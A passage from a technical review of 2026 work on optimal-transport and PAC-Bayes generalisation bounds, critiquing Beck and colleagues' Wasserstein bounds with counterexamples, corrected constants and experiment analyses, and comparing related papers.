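for every example, and it bounds the gap by the square root of a multiple of G·Wp(Q, P)^p/√n, plus the usual logarithmic term.

For p > 1 the assumption is far too strong on a convex set of parameters. Take two predictors a distance r apart and cut the segment between them into k equal pieces. Over each piece the loss changes by at most G(r/k)^p, so over the whole segment it changes by at most

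k·G·(r/k)^p = G·r^p/k^(p−1)

This holds for every k, and the right-hand side tends to zero as k grows. The loss on each example is therefore the same for all predictors, and so is the generalisation gap. Hoeffding's inequality for a single predictor then gives a bound of 0.012, without a prior or transport. The same proof works whenever any two predictors are joined by a path of finite length within the class, because the total cost under ‖h − h′‖^p with p > 1 tends to zero as intermediate stops are added along the path.

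The theorem is non-trivial only where predictors cannot be joined by arbitrarily short steps, as on a finite grid. Even there it is a poor choice. On a grid with spacing 0.1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1 may need G as large as 10 to satisfy the assumption for p = 2, because neighbours 0.1 apart may differ in loss by 0.1, which is 10 × 0.1². The assumption then allows the loss to change by 10 between predictors a distance 1 apart, where the Lipschitz condition allows a change of 1.

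The rate is also slower than necessary. C_n is of order 1/√n and stands inside a square root, so the bound falls like n^(−1/4), and halving it takes sixteen times as many examples. The rate is slow because the proof factors the difference between two squared gaps into the difference between the gaps times their sum, then bounds the sum by a constant (1 in the paper, but it should be 2) rather than by something that shrinks as n grows. A second version in the supplement instead shows that the gaps are small but uses the worst-case slope 2G. Using both small quantities, as the regression theorem does, makes C_n of order 1/n.

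The bounds on the gap below are for a square grid of 441 predictors with spacing 0.1, a loss with Lipschitz constant 1, and P and Q each concentrated on a single predictor, with the two predictors a distance 1 apart. They include the factor of 2 that was missing.

| Method | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wp theorem, finite-class constant | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| The same, with both quantities small | 0.058 | 0.17 |
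| Union bound | 0.021 | 0.021 |

### A slope bound for smooth losses

The supplement contains a more useful result for p = 1. If the gradient of the loss is Hölder continuous in the parameters, meaning that it changes by at most a multiple of some power of the distance between them, then with high probability the slope of the gap is of order √(d/n). This result covers continuous classes with non-quadratic losses, the case that Amit and colleagues left open. The Hölder condition excludes the earlier example with infinitely many ever-shorter pieces, because that loss has a corner at the end of every piece.

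The constant in the result is unspecified, but a covering argument gives one. Suppose that the loss and its gradient both have Lipschitz constant 1 on the unit ball in ten dimensions. At a single predictor, the gradient of the gap is an average of n independent vectors with mean zero, so its length is at most (1 + √(2 ln(1/η)))/√n with probability at least 1 − η. A union bound over a grid of centres, 0.004 from every point of the ball, adds to the logarithm, and moving from a predictor to the nearest centre changes the gradient of the gap by at most 0.008. Altogether Lip(Δ_S) ≤ 0.133, and applying duality to the gap itself gives

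Δ_S(Q) ≤ 0.133·W1(Q, P) + 0.014

At W1 = 0.1, this bound is 0.027, compared with 0.034 for the repaired bound of Haddouche and Guedj, which does not need a smooth gradient. It is tighter than uniform convergence over the ball, which gives 0.072, when W1 is below about 0.44.

### Regression on a grid

In Beck and colleagues' first experiment, the inputs are random points in the unit disc and the outputs are ⟨w*, x⟩ plus a little Gaussian noise, with w* = (0.5, −0.5). The predictors form a finite grid in [−1, 1]², and P and Q are Gaussians restricted to that grid. The loss is the absolute error raised to a power α, scaled and capped at 1. The experiment varies one factor at a time.

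As n grows, all the bounds fall at about the same rate. As the prior and posterior move apart, the KL divergence rises sharply, but the KL bound stays competitive because it multiplies the divergence by a smaller constant. As the common width σ of the two Gaussians shrinks, the KL bound is tighter at first, but the transport bounds are tighter once σ is small enough. At σ ≤ 0.05, the computed KL divergence is infinite.

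The paper acknowledges that this infinity is a floating-point overflow. The true divergence for a shift of length 1 at σ = 0.05 is about 200, which gives a McAllester bound of 0.10 when n = 10,000. On a finite grid of M predictors, a learner can also keep KL below ln(2M) for every Q by mixing the prior half and half with the uniform distribution. This adds at most ln 2 to KL when the original prior was good. With 441 predictors, the KL bound never exceeds 0.031.

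More concave costs generally did better in this experiment, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the regression theorem. Beck and colleagues suggest that this is because the mass has to travel far, and concave costs grow more slowly over long distances. The loss probably matters too. If α is below 1, the loss is steep where the error is near zero, so its Lipschitz constant depends on the grid spacing and can be large, whereas its constant with respect to the cost r^α does not depend on the spacing.

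A further experiment, with 200 linear classifiers that predict income from census data, is designed to make KL fail. The prior mixes a distribution concentrated on the k best classifiers with the uniform distribution, which has weight η. The weight ranges from 0.1 down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and zero is also tested. KL is infinite at η = 0 if k < 200. For positive η, it is at most ln(200/η), which is 7.6 at η = 0.1 and 236 at η = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. With n = 10,000, the corresponding bounds are 0.03 and 0.11, and there is no reason to choose the smaller weight.

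### Threes and fives

The classification experiment uses Pendigits, a collection of digits written with a pen on a tablet, and the task is to tell 3 from 5. Beck and colleagues train a small network on 40% of the data and freeze it as a feature extractor. The predictors are linear classifiers on its features. The prior is N(μ_P, σ²I), where μ_P also comes from that 40%. Training on another 30% gives a target μ*, and the last 30% is for testing. The posteriors lie on the line through the two centres:

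Q_t = N(μ_P + t(μ* − μ_P), σ²I), for t from 0 to 1.5

so t = 1 is the trained posterior and larger values overshoot it. The KL bound is tighter for small t, and the transport bounds are tighter from about t = 0.8.

The closed forms explain the crossover. With D = ‖μ* − μ_P‖,

KL(Q_t‖P) = t²D²/(2σ²) and Wp(Q_t, P) = tD

One grows quadratically and the other linearly. KL starts with the advantage of a smaller coefficient and eventually loses it. Apart from a ln 2, McAllester's bound and a W1 bound with constant C_n are equal at

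t = 4(n − 1)σ²C_n/D

Doubling σ therefore moves the crossover four times as far out, which would put it beyond the end of the experiment. The value 0.8 depends on the chosen width at least as much as on the two distances.

The transport curves have a more serious problem. The zero-one loss jumps as the parameters change, so no finite C_n satisfies the condition on Δ_S² for a cost that goes to zero with the distance. The constants in this experiment come from the VC dimension, which does not limit the slope of the gap, as the supplement explains. Only the total-variation bound is a guarantee, up to a constant that the VC theorem leaves unspecified. But once KL(Q_t‖P) reaches 10, the total variation between the two Gaussians is 0.97, so the prior can hardly tighten that bound.

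The comparison also keeps the form of the bound fixed, which isolates the effect of the distance but leaves out the best KL bound. When a classifier makes few errors, the binary KL bound can be several times smaller than McAllester's. Beck and colleagues expect the same substitution to work in the bounds of Seeger, Maurer and Catoni. For binary KL, the condition would then apply to kl(R_S(h), R(h)), whose derivative in R(h) is (R − R_S)/(R(1 − R)). This derivative can be very large when the risk is small, which is where the binary KL bound is most useful.

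In *Integral Probability Boundaries*, Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026) replace the usual additive bound, E_Q[f] ≤ E_P[f] + d_F(Q, P), with the best possible bound for each value of E_P[f]. For functions between 0 and 1 the gain can be large. If P and Q are standard Gaussians one unit apart and E_P[f] = 0.01, the total-variation bound on E_Q[f] is 0.39 and the refined one is 0.09. They meet a related obstacle with Lipschitz functions, where the gain is zero because adding a constant to f changes E_P[f] to any desired value without changing E_Q[f] − E_P[f]. This argument does not apply to a loss that is both Lipschitz and bounded, but when P and Q are each concentrated on a single predictor, a distance r apart, the refined bound is still only E_P[f] + r, capped at 1.

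### Generalisation as sensitivity

Beck and colleagues compare their condition on Δ_S² with the assumptions in Raginsky and Recht's April 2026 paper, *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*. Raginsky and Recht start from two fixed datasets, one for training and one for testing, and ask how much the solution of the training problem would change if the data changed. They use probability only at the end, to determine when the two datasets are likely to be similar.

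Their result for support vector machines shows how this works. Let f_S be the shortest vector that classifies all n examples with margin at least 1, and suppose that no input is longer than R. The optimality conditions give each example a weight β_i ≥ 0, and the weights add up to ‖f_S‖². If one removes example i and trains again, the new classifier falls short of the required margin on that example by at most R²β_i. Summing over i gives

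average shortfall on the left-out example ≤ R²‖f_S‖²/n

for any dataset that can be separated at all. If the examples are independent and some vector of length B achieves margin 1 on all of them, the expected error rate on new data is at most R²B²/n. (The paper asks only for a margin of 0, which the zero vector also achieves.) With R = 1, B = 10 and n = 10,000 this is 0.01. For interpolation with the smallest norm, the squared error on the test set is similarly at most a constant times the increase in squared norm that fitting the test set as well would require.

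The theorem closest to the transport bounds concerns losses that curve upwards around their minimum. It uses the Lipschitz constant κ of the difference between test and training loss near the minimisers of the training loss. This is Lip(Δ_S) restricted to that region, with a test set in place of the population. If the training loss grows at least as fast as c times the squared distance from its minimisers, then every exact minimiser of the test loss in that region lies within κ/c of a minimiser of the training loss.

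The probabilistic version needs only the gradient at a single point, the best predictor for the whole population. That point does not depend on the sample, so the squared length of the average gradient error there is of order 1/n, without a covering argument or a supremum. If gradients have length at most 1 and Lipschitz constant M, and grow at a rate of at least α away from the minimum, the expected excess risk of the trained predictor over the best one is at most M/(2α²n), which is 0.0002 for M = 1, α = 0.5 and n = 10,000. This guarantee requires the curvature assumption and covers one training rule instead of all posteriors.

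None of this needs a change of measure, since there is no prior and the trained predictor is a single point. Raginsky and Recht say that PAC-Bayes bounds can't be treated deterministically in this way. This is true of the prior term, which is small only because P is independent of the sample, but the duality step is deterministic and works for any two datasets.

### Other transport bounds of 2026

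Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, also move the trained predictor, but their bound includes the change in loss that the move causes instead of a Lipschitz constant times a distance. They shift the weights, add Gaussian noise, use mutual information to bound the average gap of the resulting predictor, and add the difference in loss. The shift may depend on everything that happened in training. Where the loss is flat, even a long move adds little to the bound. For ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they report a bound only a few per cent above the true gap. The bound applies to the gap averaged over samples, and the reported values rely on a second-order approximation of the loss and on validation data.

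Most of the year's other transport bounds measure distances between sets of examples, not between predictors. If the loss has Lipschitz constant L_z in the example, duality gives

|Δ_S(h)| ≤ L_z·W1(data distribution, sample)

for every h at once. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) proves a bound of this type for models trained to withstand deliberately altered inputs, and *Generalization error bounds for two-layer neural networks with Lipschitz loss function* (2026) also applies duality to data distributions. *Generalization Bounds on Optimal Control for Transformer Training and Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* (2026) bounds the average W1 distance between two empirical distributions and then its fluctuations. In *Transductive Generalization for GNNs via Optimal Transport* (2026), which concerns networks that label the nodes of a graph, the transport runs from the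 training nodes of each class to the test nodes of the same class.

These bounds need no prior or posterior, so they do not replace the Donsker-Varadhan step. They also shrink slowly in high dimensions, because the W1 distance between a sample of n examples and a distribution spread over k > 2 dimensions falls only at the rate n^(−1/k). With k = 10, halving the bound takes about a thousand times as many examples. For data that lie near a lower-dimensional surface, the theorem on adversarial training replaces k with roughly the dimension of that surface.
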